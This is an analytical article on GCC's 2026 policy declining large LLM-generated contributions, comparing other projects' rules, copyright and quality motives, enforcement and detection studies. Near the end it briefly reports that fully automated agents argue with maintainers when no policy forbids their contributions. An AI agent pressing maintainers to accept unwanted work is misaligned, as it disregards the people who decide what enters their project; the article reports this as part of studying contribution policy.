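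GCC and LLVM hardly differ on the role of people. In a draft that LLVM developers debated in late 2025, Reid Kleckner wrote that contributors must review, test and understand whatever they submit. Reviewers could use AI tools, but an AI should not make the final decision to accept a change. GCC has equivalents of both rules. The draft also encouraged contributors to disclose when a tool had generated a significant part of the work, and suggested the "Assisted-by:" line that GCC now requires.

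Kleckner's draft focused mainly on protecting reviewers. It calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more of the project's effort than the contribution is worth. A maintainer who received one could paste in a standard reply, add a label and stop responding until the author made the patch smaller or more useful. Several developers had doubts. One pointed out that the label amounts to an accusation, which some reviewers would be reluctant to make, and that a colleague of the author might approve the patch once everyone else had stopped responding. GCC has no such procedure, and its policy asks maintainers to guide people who break the rules.

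LLVM's draft makes contributors responsible for copyright. They must make sure that they have the right to submit the code, "typically" because they, their employer or their collaborators own the copyright. The draft also says that the contributor "is always the author". This establishes whom the project holds responsible, but not who the author is in law. Albert's argument for personal responsibility has the same gap. The gap matters less to LLVM because its permissive licence already lets companies put its code into closed products.

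A permissive licence doesn't help with copied code. One developer in the debate raised this problem and wanted a complete ban, partly because neither the author nor the reviewer of a patch has the information to tell whether an LLM has reproduced somebody else's work. Wakely made the same argument on the GCC list a few months later. Developers of both compilers had heard it by the time their projects settled on a policy, but the projects came to opposite conclusions.

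LLVM's draft, QEMU's proposal and GCC's policy all mention a number of lines, but for different purposes. For LLVM, Kleckner advised newcomers to keep their first patches below 150 added lines, not counting tests, so that reviews stayed manageable. The advice applied whether or not they had used AI, and Kleckner called the figure "completely arbitrary", a rough impression from looking at recent changes. QEMU's proposed 20-line threshold would limit both the legal damage and the amount of review. GCC's threshold of about 15 lines comes from the GNU Project's rule for copyright paperwork. The difference between LLVM's and GCC's numbers doesn't measure how tolerant each project is of AI, since LLVM would accept a generated patch of 1,000 lines from an established contributor who understood it.

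### The Linux kernel, Fedora and Debian

A project's licence is a poor guide to its AI policy. The Linux kernel accepts generated code and QEMU bans it, although both are copyleft projects largely under version 2 of the GPL and both rely on the DCO. Zig and Godot have strict rules despite using permissive licences.

The Linux kernel's debate began after developer Sasha Levin revealed in June 2025 that an LLM had written one of Levin's patches. According to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), the disclosure surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Developers then argued over how to label such work. David Alan Gilbert suggested "Generated-by", while Levin preferred the existing "Co-developed-by" tag, which normally credits a person. David Hildenbrand thought a new tag such as "Assisted-by" more appropriate.

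Supporters of a tag argued that if a particular tool turned out to cause a certain kind of bug, or to copy protected code, developers could search for everything it had helped to write. Such a search works only if the tag names the tool, which GCC's policy doesn't require. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information matters only during review, and that keeping it permanently gives AI companies free advertising. Steve Rostedt proposed requiring contributors to disclose AI use whenever the tool had created an algorithm for them. His test resembles the idea, debated in Guix, of judging generated code by its creativity instead of its length.

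By April 2026 the kernel had a policy that an LLM can't sign the DCO and that its help should be labelled "Assisted-by". GCC's first draft, which Wakely described on the GCC mailing list (2026), had the same two rules but already barred generated code, which the kernel accepts. On copyright, Levin said that the person who signs off an LLM-generated patch vouches for it, as with any other patch. Corbet doubted that this would reassure maintainers, because submitters are probably no better able than maintainers to judge where the code came from.

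Fedora, another Linux distribution, chose disclosure in autumn 2025. According to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025), contributors must disclose the use of AI when they take a significant part of a contribution from a tool "without changes". GCC's requirement is stricter because its tag applies to any LLM-generated content, including a six-line fix that the contributor has edited. Under Fedora's wording, a contributor who had revised a generated draft throughout could leave out the label. Kleckner's LLVM draft borrowed passages from Fedora's original proposal, which some LLVM developers disliked because it seemed to promote AI.

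In February 2026 Debian's developers discussed a general resolution, a formal vote of the project, that would allow AI-assisted contributions. Part of the discussion was about how companies train the tools. Theodore Tso pointed out that an LLM needs to learn from ordinary text as well as code, and that this text includes mailing list archives, where the licence of a code fragment may be unclear. Jonathan Dowland agreed, and noted that Debian has no clear licence for its own archives. He still tentatively thought that enough public domain and freely licensed text exists to train a useful LLM that would meet Debian's standards for free software. Tso also complained that people hold LLMs to a higher standard than human programmers. Dowland replied that a different standard is appropriate because LLMs are tools.

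Debian developers were asking whether a free software project should rely on tools made from material of uncertain licence, even if the resulting patch is harmless. GCC's policy doesn't go that far. It allows contributors to use any LLM for research, debugging or patch review, regardless of how its maker trained it.

### The GNU toolchain and Emacs

GCC's rule is more permissive than those of the most closely related projects. GNU Binutils also bans legally significant AI-generated code but, unlike GCC, makes no exception for tests.

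The proposed policy for elfutils, a toolchain project outside the GNU Project, is stricter still. It came out of a December 2025 discussion in which participants cited uncertainty about copyright as one reason for it. The policy has two exceptions, neither of which requires disclosure. Contributors may include LLM output that consists only of trivial changes, such as corrected spelling or code formatting, and they may use an LLM that helps them write without producing any of the content, as with speech-to-text. GCC would accept a generated six-line bug fix with a tag, but this policy would not allow it. elfutils would review the policy after the copyright status of LLM output became clearer, along with whether contributors can certify it under the DCO.

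The only evidence about glibc's and GDB's rules comes from O'Donell's emails during the June dispute over Claude subscriptions. The offer of a complete ban as a stop-gap suggests that the projects had no detailed rules yet. O'Donell hoped that GCC's working group would lead to matching policies. These would help people who work on several of the projects, since a new processor feature may need changes to the compiler, the assembler, the debugger and the C library. For now, someone who has an LLM generate tests for all four can be sure only that GCC's maintainers are free to accept them.

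Emacs is temporarily refusing generated code while it waits for the GNU Project to decide, whereas GCC set its own rule without waiting. The Emacs refusal, as given in the message that mistermodal reposted, has no line count and no exceptions, presumably because nobody meant it to last.

### How common are bans?

Bans extend beyond GNU and compilers. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including the photo manager immich, the image-processing library libvips and the operating system Redox. The maintainers of another listed project, a collection of add-ons for Claude, stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because they were receiving too many.

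Twenty-two is best read as a minimum number of projects with some kind of ban. It doesn't measure what share of projects ban generated code, because visitors suggest entries by pasting in a GitHub link, which favours popular projects on GitHub and people who already care about the subject. Projects that work by email, as GCC does, are easy to miss. The label "Banned" also covers very different rules, and several of the listed projects would allow code that GCC refuses. The search engine Meilisearch excludes AI-generated content only from external contributions, so its own staff can use it. The PDF tool pdfcpu refuses only work that AI tools have "substantially" created. The public domain library stb refuses even bug reports that an AI has analysed.

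### The main rules side by side

| Project | Rule | Threshold | Disclosure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (July 2026) | Declines generated or derived contributions, except tests | "Legally significant", about 15 lines by the GNU rule | "Assisted-by:" tag required | None on the policy page |
| Zig | Bans LLM code, prose, editing, translation and bug finding | None | Not applicable | Trust in contributors and review load |
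| Ladybird (June 2026) | Takes code only from maintainers, who may use AI | None | None announced | Security, trust and responsibility |
| Godot (announced 2026) | Bans substantial generated code | "Substantial", with menial uses allowed | Required | Review load, training of newcomers and responsibility |
| QEMU (June 2025) | Declines generated or derived contributions | None | Not applicable | Contributors can't certify the code's legal status |
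| QEMU (proposed May 2026) | Would allow mechanical changes, small fixes, documentation and tests | 20 lines for bug fixes | "AI-used-for:" line | Risk of copying and review load |
| Gentoo (April 2024) | Bans content created with AI assistance | None | Not applicable | Copyright, ethics and quality |
| Codeberg (July 2026) | Won't host mostly generated projects | "Mostly" generated | None | Cost of storage and builds |
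| elfutils (proposed) | Bans contributions containing LLM output | Trivial changes allowed | Not required for the permitted uses | Uncertainty about copyright, among others |
| Emacs | Refuses generated code for now | None | Not applicable | Precaution until the GNU Project decides |
| LLVM (draft, late 2025) | Accepts generated code if a human answers for it | None; newcomers advised to stay below 150 lines | Encouraged | Review load and accountability |
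| Linux kernel | Accepts generated code if a human signs off | None | "Assisted-by" tag | Tracing bugs and copyright problems, according to supporters of a tag |

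## Is the ban about copyright or about code quality?

The ban on large generated changes is mainly about copyright, judging by its wording and the reasons Wakely gave in April. GCC's developers also worried about plausible-looking mistakes and overworked reviewers, which better explains some of the policy's other rules. The steering committee hasn't published a full explanation, so people who read the announcement came up with their own.

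### How readers explained the ban

It's FOSS and Borisov described the ban as a legal rule, and Borisov replaced GCC's term "legally significant" with "copyright-significant". The Developpez article, *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code*, described GCC as one of a series of projects reacting to the poor quality of AI-generated code. That explanation is closer to Zig's and Godot's reasons than to anything GCC has published.

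Slashdot posted part of Borisov's article, and most of the highly rated comments there assumed that the ban was about copyright. A reader called gweihir worried that the GPL might stop protecting GCC if too much of the code had no copyright, or that the code might belong to somebody else. Another reader, Nurgled, thought the project wanted to shift liability, so that if an owner sued over copied code, GCC could point to its rule and to the contributor who had broken it.

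A few Slashdot readers argued about quality. One described a coworker whose AI tool kept breaking working code because it had lost track of special cases it once handled. Another thought GCC is largely complete and needs stability more than speed. Someone replied that they would drop GCC immediately for a compiler with 5% better performance.

On Hacker News, one commenter supported the rule because an unnoticed mistake in GCC could end up in countless other programs. Someone replied that this was an excellent reason, if true, but thought "legally significant" pointed to copyright.

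According to lechynte's summary, the debate on the Linux news site LWN was less about the law. Willy Tarreau, who develops the network software HAProxy, cared most about who takes responsibility for the code. Luca Boccassi of systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, wrote that there are "only good PRs or bad PRs" (pull requests). A project with that view would need no special rule for LLMs.

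A few days after calling copyright "the real driver" of the policy, the same blogger proposed a deeper reason in *Why compiler people say no to AI-generated code* (lechynte.srht.site). The blogger argues that a compiler patch amounts to a claim that the code does the right thing for every possible input, and that an LLM can't support that claim by passing some tests. A compiler that turns a correct program into a wrong one may cause a failure somewhere else years later.

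The argument describes a real danger but explains GCC's rule poorly. Much of it comes from a discussion of a 2023 Meta paper in which an LLM did the compiler's optimising. An LLM that writes part of GCC produces an ordinary patch, which people can read and test before anyone relies on it. GCC doesn't ask human contributors to prove their patches correct for every input. It also lets maintainers accept six generated lines, even though six wrong lines can do as much damage as 60.

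### Testing the two motives against the policy

If GCC's drafters were worried about copyright, they would probably borrow a threshold from copyright practice and let people use LLMs freely for anything that leaves no generated text in the patch. If they were worried about quality, they would want to stop bad patches of any size and let maintainers accept good large ones. The table compares GCC's clauses with these expectations.

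| Clause | Copyright motive | Quality motive |
|---|---|---|
| GCC declines large generated changes but may accept small ones | Fits: short code is less likely to have an owner | Poor fit: small changes can contain serious errors |
| There is no exception for excellent patches or trusted authors | Fits: skill doesn't settle who owns the code | Poor fit, unless reviewers can't tell good patches from bad |
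| The ban covers code "derived from" LLM output | Fits: protected text may survive rewriting | Poor fit: careful rewriting should improve the code |
| Contributors may use LLMs for research, analysis and debugging | Fits: no output enters GCC | Fits: a person still writes the code |
| Generated tests of any size may be acceptable | Partly fits: tests are easy to remove but can infringe copyright | Partly fits: tests are easy to remove but can expect wrong answers |
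| Imported code is exempt | Poor fit: the legal risk is the same | Partly fits: another project has reviewed the code |
| Generated content needs an "Assisted-by:" tag | Fits: the tag helps people trace doubtful code | Fits: the tag alerts reviewers |
| Only a human may sign the DCO | Fits | Neutral |
| The submitter must understand the change and answer questions | Neutral | Fits |
| A human must decide whether to include it | Neutral | Fits |

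The size limit is the best evidence that the ban is about copyright. The effort of reviewing long patches would be a reason to limit handwritten ones too, and 15 lines would be a very low limit for that purpose compared with the 150 that LLVM's draft suggested to newcomers.

A project worried about quality might still choose a blanket ban because sorting good patches from bad takes too much work. Loris Cro gave roughly this reason for Zig's ban, which covers even one-line generated fixes. But GCC lets its maintainers judge small generated fixes on their merits, though not large ones.

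The ban's wording isn't conclusive, because GCC seems to have taken much of it from QEMU and GNU Binutils. Both projects had legal reasons for their bans, so some clauses may reflect their motives more than GCC's. But Wakely's reasons in April were also legal, and he later led the working group.

Copyright explains very little of what GCC requires of people. Contributors must be able to explain their patches, and agents can't have commit access, but neither rule affects who owns the code. These rules look much more like LLVM's draft policy, whose main aim was to protect reviewers.

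The committee's announcement also suggests more than one motive, since the committee expects to revisit the rule both as the tools develop and as the law becomes clearer. Better tools would matter most to a project concerned with code quality, though they might also reduce the copyright risk by copying less.

### What worried GCC's developers

In April, Richard Biener worried about trusting newcomers and about the parts of GCC that few people know well, because LLMs are "so convincing in their hallucinations". He added that the underlying problem was the neglected code, which any contribution could make worse.

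Biener still hoped for "sensible use of LLMs", according to GCC Newspaper. He suggested finishing "long neglected partial transitions", in which developers have moved part of the compiler to a new internal design but left the rest on the old one. He didn't think LLMs were ready to implement new compiler features. Eric Botcazou agreed and wanted to keep changes local, so that any mistakes would be local too. Thomas Koenig wanted reviewers to take special care with generated code, but wasn't sure how to make that a formal rule.

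GCC's July policy doesn't follow these suggestions. Finishing a transition usually means changing a lot of code. Maintainers could perhaps treat a purely repetitive conversion as legally insignificant under the GNU guidelines, but they would have to decline one that required substantial new code. A local change, in Botcazou's sense, also isn't necessarily a short one. A 200-line optimisation might affect only one kind of loop, while a two-line change to a shared function could affect every program GCC compiles. If quality had been the main motive, the drafters could have used Botcazou's distinction.

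Some developers had both kinds of objection. Pinski complained that LLMs produce code whose copyright status is doubtful, are closed to many people, and harm the environment. Pinski also noted that OpenJDK cites safety and security as well as intellectual property.

Jerry D (2026), who had started the mailing list discussion, agreed that an LLM working without human interaction would "produce garbage". But he thought the critics were overlooking that Albert went back and forth with the LLM and that several reviewers then tested the results. He said GCC's Fortran developers discuss patches in chat channels as well as by email. One of Albert's own projects had received automatically generated contributions that he called "completely useless".

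### Who will answer the bug reports?

Tarreau asked on LWN, "who will respond to future bug reports?" He described AI-generated submissions from people who use accounts with random names and disposable email addresses, then disappear. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may have to fix it three years later without the submitter's help.

Tarreau also argued that reviewing a generated fix can take almost as long as writing one, because the reviewer has to understand it fully before taking responsibility for it. If so, the contributor saves time but the project may save very little. Tarreau did think LLMs could help maintainers group related topics so they switch between tasks less often.

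GCC's policy deals with part of this problem by requiring the submitter to be ready to answer questions. GCC also already expects to be able to reach anyone who signs the DCO if a problem comes up later. But it can't make a volunteer stay for three years, and people who write their own patches leave too.

The size limit doesn't help much here either. It allows a stranger to submit six generated lines and disappear, but prohibits a maintainer who has looked after the same code for 20 years from contributing 60 generated lines. Ladybird's rule fits Tarreau's concern better because it allows only the project's maintainers to submit code, with or without AI.

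### Albert's record in GCC

Christopher Albert's patches are the best direct evidence of how LLM-assisted code has fared in GCC. GCC Newspaper reports that Albert made his list of commits public after other developers couldn't open it, along with the repository that shows how he works. GCC's commit log includes one of his Fortran fixes, which corrects how the compiler repacks certain array arguments in memory.

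Albert's patches, written with an LLM, passed GCC's normal review, and he had privately told the reviewers about the tools. This is good evidence against the idea that generated code can't meet GCC's standards.

A list of accepted commits doesn't show how often AI-generated patches fail, because it leaves out the patches that reviewers rejected and because acceptance doesn't prove that a change is correct. GCC's developers could test this by comparing how many later bug reports trace back to Albert's commits and how many to similar handwritten ones.

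Albert's experience is also weak evidence of what newcomers would send, because he directed the tools closely and had reviewers willing to work with him. Fortran may also be a lower-risk case, because a mistake in GCC's Fortran-specific code normally affects only Fortran programs, whereas a mistake in a shared optimisation can affect every language GCC compiles. His experience is therefore a better reply to Pinski than to Biener.

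### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when AI tools sped up work across one software company. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

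The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a control for general trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with experience. The new pull requests were larger than before, and a greater share of them were features and bug fixes. But developers didn't reverse merged changes more often, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

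That result weakens the assumption that more generated code must mean more bad code, but it applies only partly to GCC. The company makes customer support software, and its newer repositories gained the most. Its older ones hardly gained at all, and even its oldest code dates only from 2012, while GCC is decades old.

The number of reversals is also a weak measure of compiler quality. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault and decides that removing the change is the best fix. A subtle mistake in an optimisation may go unnoticed for years, and a function that works but is hard to maintain may never be reversed.

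The findings about review are more worrying for GCC. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. The company could rely on paid staff and buy more automated review, but GCC requires a human decision on every patch and, as Biener pointed out, has few experts on some parts of the compiler. If submissions doubled, those experts would have to review faster or let the queue grow.

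### How AI-written patches fare in open source

Open source projects accept AI-written pull requests at very different rates depending on the tool. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that projects accepted 85.8% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about 55% of those from Devin and GitHub Copilot, and 82.6% of those from people. Acceptance rates are a weak measure of quality, because some projects merge nearly everything they receive.

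*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows that overall merge rates can be misleading. Among pull requests for code that sets up servers and cloud services, projects merged 87.4% of those from undisclosed agents and 78.9% of those from humans. But within the same repository, the merge rate was four percentage points lower for undisclosed agents than for humans, and about ten points lower for disclosed agents. The larger gap for disclosed agents could mean that reviewers distrust the label, or that people disclose agents in different kinds of work.

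*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. The projects merged those created with Claude Code less often than the human ones, so the gap isn't only due to differences between developers who use AI and those who don't.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares fixes for slow code in repositories that receive them from both agents and people, and finds that the gap in merge rates arises at the approval step. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the human ones, but projects merged about 95% of the approved fixes from each group. Projects also merged 61% of the human fixes that had no outside approval, usually because the author merged them personally. The study doesn't establish what reviewers disliked about the agents' fixes, and some reviewers may have ignored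 them.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes an earlier study in which Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests from AI agents. They found that the main causes of rejection were abandonment by reviewers, duplication, and failed builds or tests. GCC requires contributors to build and test the compiler before posting a patch, which should prevent many of the failed builds. Duplicate and abandoned patches would still waste time.

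*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives some support to Biener's view of which tasks suit an LLM. It found that projects accepted maintenance work from agents more often than new features or bug fixes. Acceptance rates were particularly high for documentation, reaching 92% for Codex. GCC's policy allows some generated bug fixes but probably excludes a generated chapter of the manual, which again suggests that the drafters weren't sorting tasks by how well LLMs perform them.

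The evidence on newcomers is less favourable to Biener. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people with no earlier work in the code submitted 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests and 61.0% of human-only ones, so AI seems to bring in slightly more newcomers. But projects merged up to 84.8% of newcomers' AI-assisted work, against 78.4% of their work without AI. Established contributors did worse with AI than without it. AI may help newcomers more, or they may use it for easier changes.

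None of these projects reviews code quite as GCC does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 57.6% of the agents' pull requests with a recorded review were reviewed only by other AI agents. For human pull requests, the figure was 52.9%. A high merge rate under those conditions can't show that a patch would satisfy a GCC maintainer.

### How AI-written patches fare in compilers

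Studies of LLVM apply much better to GCC, because LLVM does the same job and has a similarly demanding test suite. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs to fix recent bugs in the part of LLVM that optimises programs. With an agent designed for this work, GPT-5 produced patches that passed the tests for 52% of the bugs.

The researchers then had active LLVM developers read the patches. Every combination of LLM and agent had correctly fixed fewer than 21% of the bugs, so well over half of GPT-5's passing patches were wrong. The tests were extensive, averaging more than 700 for the affected compiler component. This is close to Biener's fear of code that looks convincing and passes the tests but needs an expert to see the mistake.

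Zheng and colleagues didn't ask the LLMs to revise their patches in response to expert reviews, so the fair comparison is with human first drafts. When LLVM's developers first submitted their own fixes for these bugs, reviewers accepted fewer than half without asking for further bug fixes.

The sizes of the fixes also suggest that GCC's ban wasn't designed to keep out convincing mistakes. About three-quarters of the bugs needed changes to only one function, and the human fixes for those averaged nine lines. GCC's exemption for small changes could allow generated fixes of that length. A rule meant to keep out convincing mistakes would be unlikely to exempt so much ordinary bug fixing.

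*LLVM-Bench* (2026) is more reassuring about the wrong patches that testing catches. Nearly two-thirds of them wouldn't apply to the source code, and many others didn't compile. Only about 0.5% changed the right lines and then failed the tests. GCC's requirements should expose most such failures before a reviewer spends time on them. The patches that Zheng and colleagues worried about passed every test, so this screening wouldn't stop them.

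An LLM can also write correct code that is unpleasant to maintain. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) examined small LLVM optimisations similar in kind to Gupta's absolute-value rule for GCC. Counting lines added minus lines removed, the agents wrote 27 to 44 more lines than the human authors did. Their most common failure was a rule that was too narrow. For example, a rule might match the exact pattern in a bug report but miss the same calculation written in a slightly different order. If a compiler accumulates many narrow rules, its developers have more code to maintain and get less benefit from each rule.

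The human patches in that study also had faults, and agents sometimes found useful generalisations that people had missed. The researchers therefore suggest using agents to help review human patches. GCC's policy allows that as long as the LLM supports the human reviewer and none of its output goes into the patch.

Zheng and colleagues tested LLMs from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger, so the 21% figure is out of date. The gap between passing the tests and fixing the bug may last longer, because it depends on the tests as well as the LLM.

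### Why the motive matters

A court ruling could weaken the copyright reason for the ban without making any generated patch more reliable. If Jason Allen won his Midjourney case, for example, that would reduce the worry that nobody owns generated code. GCC would still have to consider whether the LLM copied somebody else's code, and its reviewers would have just as much work.

Better LLMs could weaken the quality case for refusing a patch while strengthening the copyright case. They might make fewer plausible-looking mistakes, but they still wouldn't be authors in law, and the people using them might own less of the resulting code. A programmer who corrects a weak LLM's output line by line may own much of the finished code, while someone who gets a perfect 60-line optimisation from a one-sentence prompt probably owns none of it.

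Review may not get easier either. If an LLM lets each contributor send twice as many good patches, GCC's experts have twice as many to understand. Reviewers at the company in He's study ran into this problem.

The motive also affects how maintainers should apply the policy to unclear cases, such as a generated optimisation that a contributor has completely rewritten. If the ban is about quality, a maintainer has little reason to refuse the new version when the contributor can defend every choice in it, but if the ban is about copyright, the maintainer has to ask whether any protected expression survived, however well the contributor understands the code.

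## Can the ban be enforced, and what does it cost?

GCC can enforce its ban against people who admit to using an LLM or who can't explain their patches. It has no reliable way to catch a competent programmer who generates a 60-line optimisation with an LLM, studies it carefully and doesn't mention the LLM.

GCC's policy has no guidance on detecting generated code, and maintainers are asked to presume good faith, so a maintainer who suspects that a submitter used an LLM can do little more than ask. Submitters must understand their changes, which gives maintainers good reason to test that understanding with detailed questions, but the answers don't show who wrote the code. Someone who has studied generated code closely may answer better than someone who wrote their own code in a hurry.

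The "Assisted-by:" tag has a similar weakness. Contributors lose nothing by adding it to a generated test, but adding it to a 60-line generated optimisation gives the maintainer a reason to decline a patch that would otherwise go through ordinary review. The Developer Certificate of Origin doesn't solve this problem because none of its clauses requires contributors to disclose the tools they used.

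### Why Albert kept quiet

Christopher Albert didn't publicly mention using AI tools on his GCC patches because he feared rejection, even though GCC had no rule against AI-assisted patches when he submitted them. When he admitted this on the GCC mailing list in April, Pinski wanted the patches rejected, which suggests that the fear was reasonable. Other contributors could easily conclude from this that admitting AI use is riskier than hiding it.

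The July policy is gentler in tone than Pinski was, but it prescribes rejection of a large generated change to the compiler. It also rules out Albert's compromise of telling his reviewers about the tools in private. A reviewer who learned the same thing today would have to decline the patch, so a contributor who wants it accepted has to hide the tools from the reviewer too.

One person's experience doesn't show that most contributors would lie, and Albert volunteered the information once GCC began to discuss a policy. His case also can't show whether reviewers recognise generated code, because he had told the reviewers.

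Moritz (2026), a participant in the Haskell compiler's debate about LLMs, described how disapproval changes what disclosure means. If a project doesn't fully accept LLM-assisted work even when the contributor meets every other requirement, labeling the code as LLM-assisted both records where it came from and singles it out as work done in a way the project dislikes.

### Can reviewers recognise generated code?

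In the LWN discussion of GCC's announcement, which lechynte summarises, the commenter quotemstr argued that "unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty". Another commenter, dskoll, thought that deliberate rule-breakers eventually slip up, since they have to answer questions about code they didn't write and keep their story consistent for years. That is plausible for regular contributors with a reputation to lose, but the risk of slipping up matters much less to someone who sends one patch from a disposable email address or who understands the generated code well.

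Alejandro Colomar, who maintains the Linux manual pages, finds it easy to tell when someone who isn't a regular contributor has used AI for a substantial patch, because the LLM makes a basic mistake two lines away from doing the same thing perfectly. The contributors he confronted admitted using AI. Some rewrote their patches by hand and others left. GCC's maintainers would have to be careful about accepting such rewrites, because a rewritten patch may still be "derived from" LLM output.

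Luca Boccassi of systemd took the opposite view, that code a competent programmer produces with a recent model, such as Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5, is "simply indistinguishable" from handwritten code.

Colomar was describing occasional contributors and Boccassi competent programmers, so both could be right. But a selection effect weakens both claims. Colomar knows only about the generated patches he caught, so he would feel just as confident whether he caught nine in ten or one in ten. Someone who already knows that an LLM produced a good patch, as Boccassi did, can't fairly judge whether a stranger would have noticed. A compiler developer on Hacker News similarly reported that careful editing "removes basically all AI smells in practice", but the developer was judging their own work. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of generated and handwritten patches, unlabelled, and count their mistakes.

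lechynte points out that maintainers would reject incompetent patches even without an AI policy, and concludes that such policies mostly affect "the honest middle", people who could use an LLM well but will obey the rule. This underestimates the value of having a written rule to point to. The same Hacker News discussion includes a report that fully automated agents have so far seemed to stop when a maintainer cites a policy against their contributions, but argue when there is no policy to cite.

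### How accurate are people and detection tools?

Recent studies of detection mostly use student exercises and benchmark programs, which are easier to collect than patches with a known origin. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators mistook 164 of 196 LLM-written programs (83.7%) for human work. The LLM was imitating students' mistakes, which probably made its programs harder to spot. The figure also doesn't show how often the annotators recognised real students' work, and they could have reached 100% by calling every program human.

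*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) tested LLMs as detectors by asking them how likely it was that an LLM had written each answer. On one programming exercise, generated answers averaged 80 to 86 out of 100, and real students' answers averaged 59.5. On another, ordinary generated answers averaged about 91 and real ones 73.1. For real answers to average 73.1, at least 46% of them must have scored above 50, so a teacher who used 50 as the cutoff would have wrongly accused nearly half the class or more.

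A model trained specifically for detection did far better. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that the model misclassified 601 of 100,000 programs and labelled only 0.42% of the human-written ones as generated. Its error rate for C++, GCC's main language, was about 1.5%, three times its rate for Python. The test used benchmark data, and some of the generated code came from older models such as CodeLlama.

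Detectors have more trouble with unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench* (2026), every detector misclassified certain human-written programs. The paper reports no typical signs of an LLM in these programs and concludes that they simply differed from the human code in the training data. In a separate task that included code written partly by humans and partly by LLMs, every detector failed on some samples from collections absent from the training data. GCC patches could cause both kinds of mistake, because GCC's formatting conventions are unusual and a contributor may mix generated lines with handwritten ones.

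Even a small error rate would lead to false accusations, because most patches are probably handwritten. Suppose GCC ran a detector on 1,000 patches, and 50 of them contained undisclosed generated code. That 5% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real share. For scale, the GCC mailing list's *May 2026 Archives by date* (2026) lists 3,402 messages to gcc-patches, though many were replies or revised patches.

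| Detector | Handwritten patches wrongly flagged | Generated patches caught | False share of accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval model at its overall rates (0.42% of human and 0.77% of generated code misjudged) | 4 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 7% |
| SemEval model at its C++ rate (1.5% of both misjudged) | 14 of 950 | 49 of 50 | 22% |
| A weaker, hypothetical detector (5% of human and 20% of generated code misjudged) | 48 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 55% |

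If only 10 of the 1,000 patches contained hidden generated code, the SemEval model at its overall rates would still flag about four innocent contributors as well as the ten who broke the rule. Those four would have little evidence that they wrote the code themselves unless they had kept early drafts. A high score might justify a few polite questions, but rejecting a patch on the score alone would be hard to reconcile with presuming good faith.

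### systemd and the Linux kernel drop their tags

systemd took Boccassi's view to its logical conclusion. It used to require a "Co-developed-by" line for AI assistance, but according to lechynte it scrapped the requirement because it had become pointless. systemd's current guidelines suggest a second reason, since they forbid crediting AI as a co-author, which is what that line does.

systemd's guidelines treat AI like *sed* and *awk*, long-established tools for automated text processing. Contributors must work out the change themselves before letting a tool do the "grunt work". People who can't show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust, and the project may exclude them. A reviewer can enforce this rule by asking questions, without finding out who or what typed the code. The contributor remains responsible for the code's compatibility with the project's licence.

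Linux kernel developers had the same argument in July. Jeff Layton wrote that "Assisted-by" tags had been required for several months, but not everyone was following the rule. Corbet replied that he thought many people just didn't know about it. Christian Brauner, who had introduced systemd's policy, wanted to leave the matter to the maintainers of each part of the kernel and doubted that anyone could enforce detailed labels across the whole project. Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the tag, which was already useful for many patches in the areas he maintains.

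The kernel's maintainers decided on 8 October to stop requiring the tag, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the change as a proposal on 16 October. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Unlike a tag, the cover letter stays in the mailing list archive and does not become part of the code's history.

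LPAR, a personal blog, objects that nobody will be able to trace serious defects to LLMs or tell the US Copyright Office which parts of the kernel people wrote. Missing records would make a lawsuit harder, but the owner of a handwritten file can still show who wrote it, so LPAR goes too far in concluding that the kernel's GPL will become unenforceable.

The kernel's experience is a bad sign for disclosure in GCC. Some kernel contributors left out the tag even though the kernel accepts generated code. GCC's contributors have a stronger reason to leave it out, because disclosing generated code can get their patch rejected. If the ban leads some of them to hide generated code, GCC will have the gap in its records that LPAR warns of, even though it keeps its tag.

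### Code committed before July 2026

The policy covers only new patches, so Albert's earlier commits stay unless someone proposes to remove them. Removing his bug fixes would bring the bugs back until someone wrote new fixes.

GCC also couldn't easily find all the older generated code. Supporters of the kernel's tags wanted them partly for such searches, though Corbet couldn't say whether they would ever be useful. GCC has no such tags for the patches Albert submitted before April, but the project could start with his public list of commits. Other contributors may have used LLMs without telling anyone.

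It's hard to tell from GCC's change log whether a contributor used an LLM. An entry from 9 April 2026, eight days before Albert's admission, gives his name, a bug number and a short description of a change to a Fortran test, but doesn't mention tools. If an LLM did generate that change, GCC would probably accept it today with a tag, because it exempts tests. Adding tags to old commits would be inconvenient, because editing a commit message in Git, which stores the project's history, changes the identifier of that commit and every later one. GCC could keep a separate list instead.

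The policy leaves two practical questions open about this older code:

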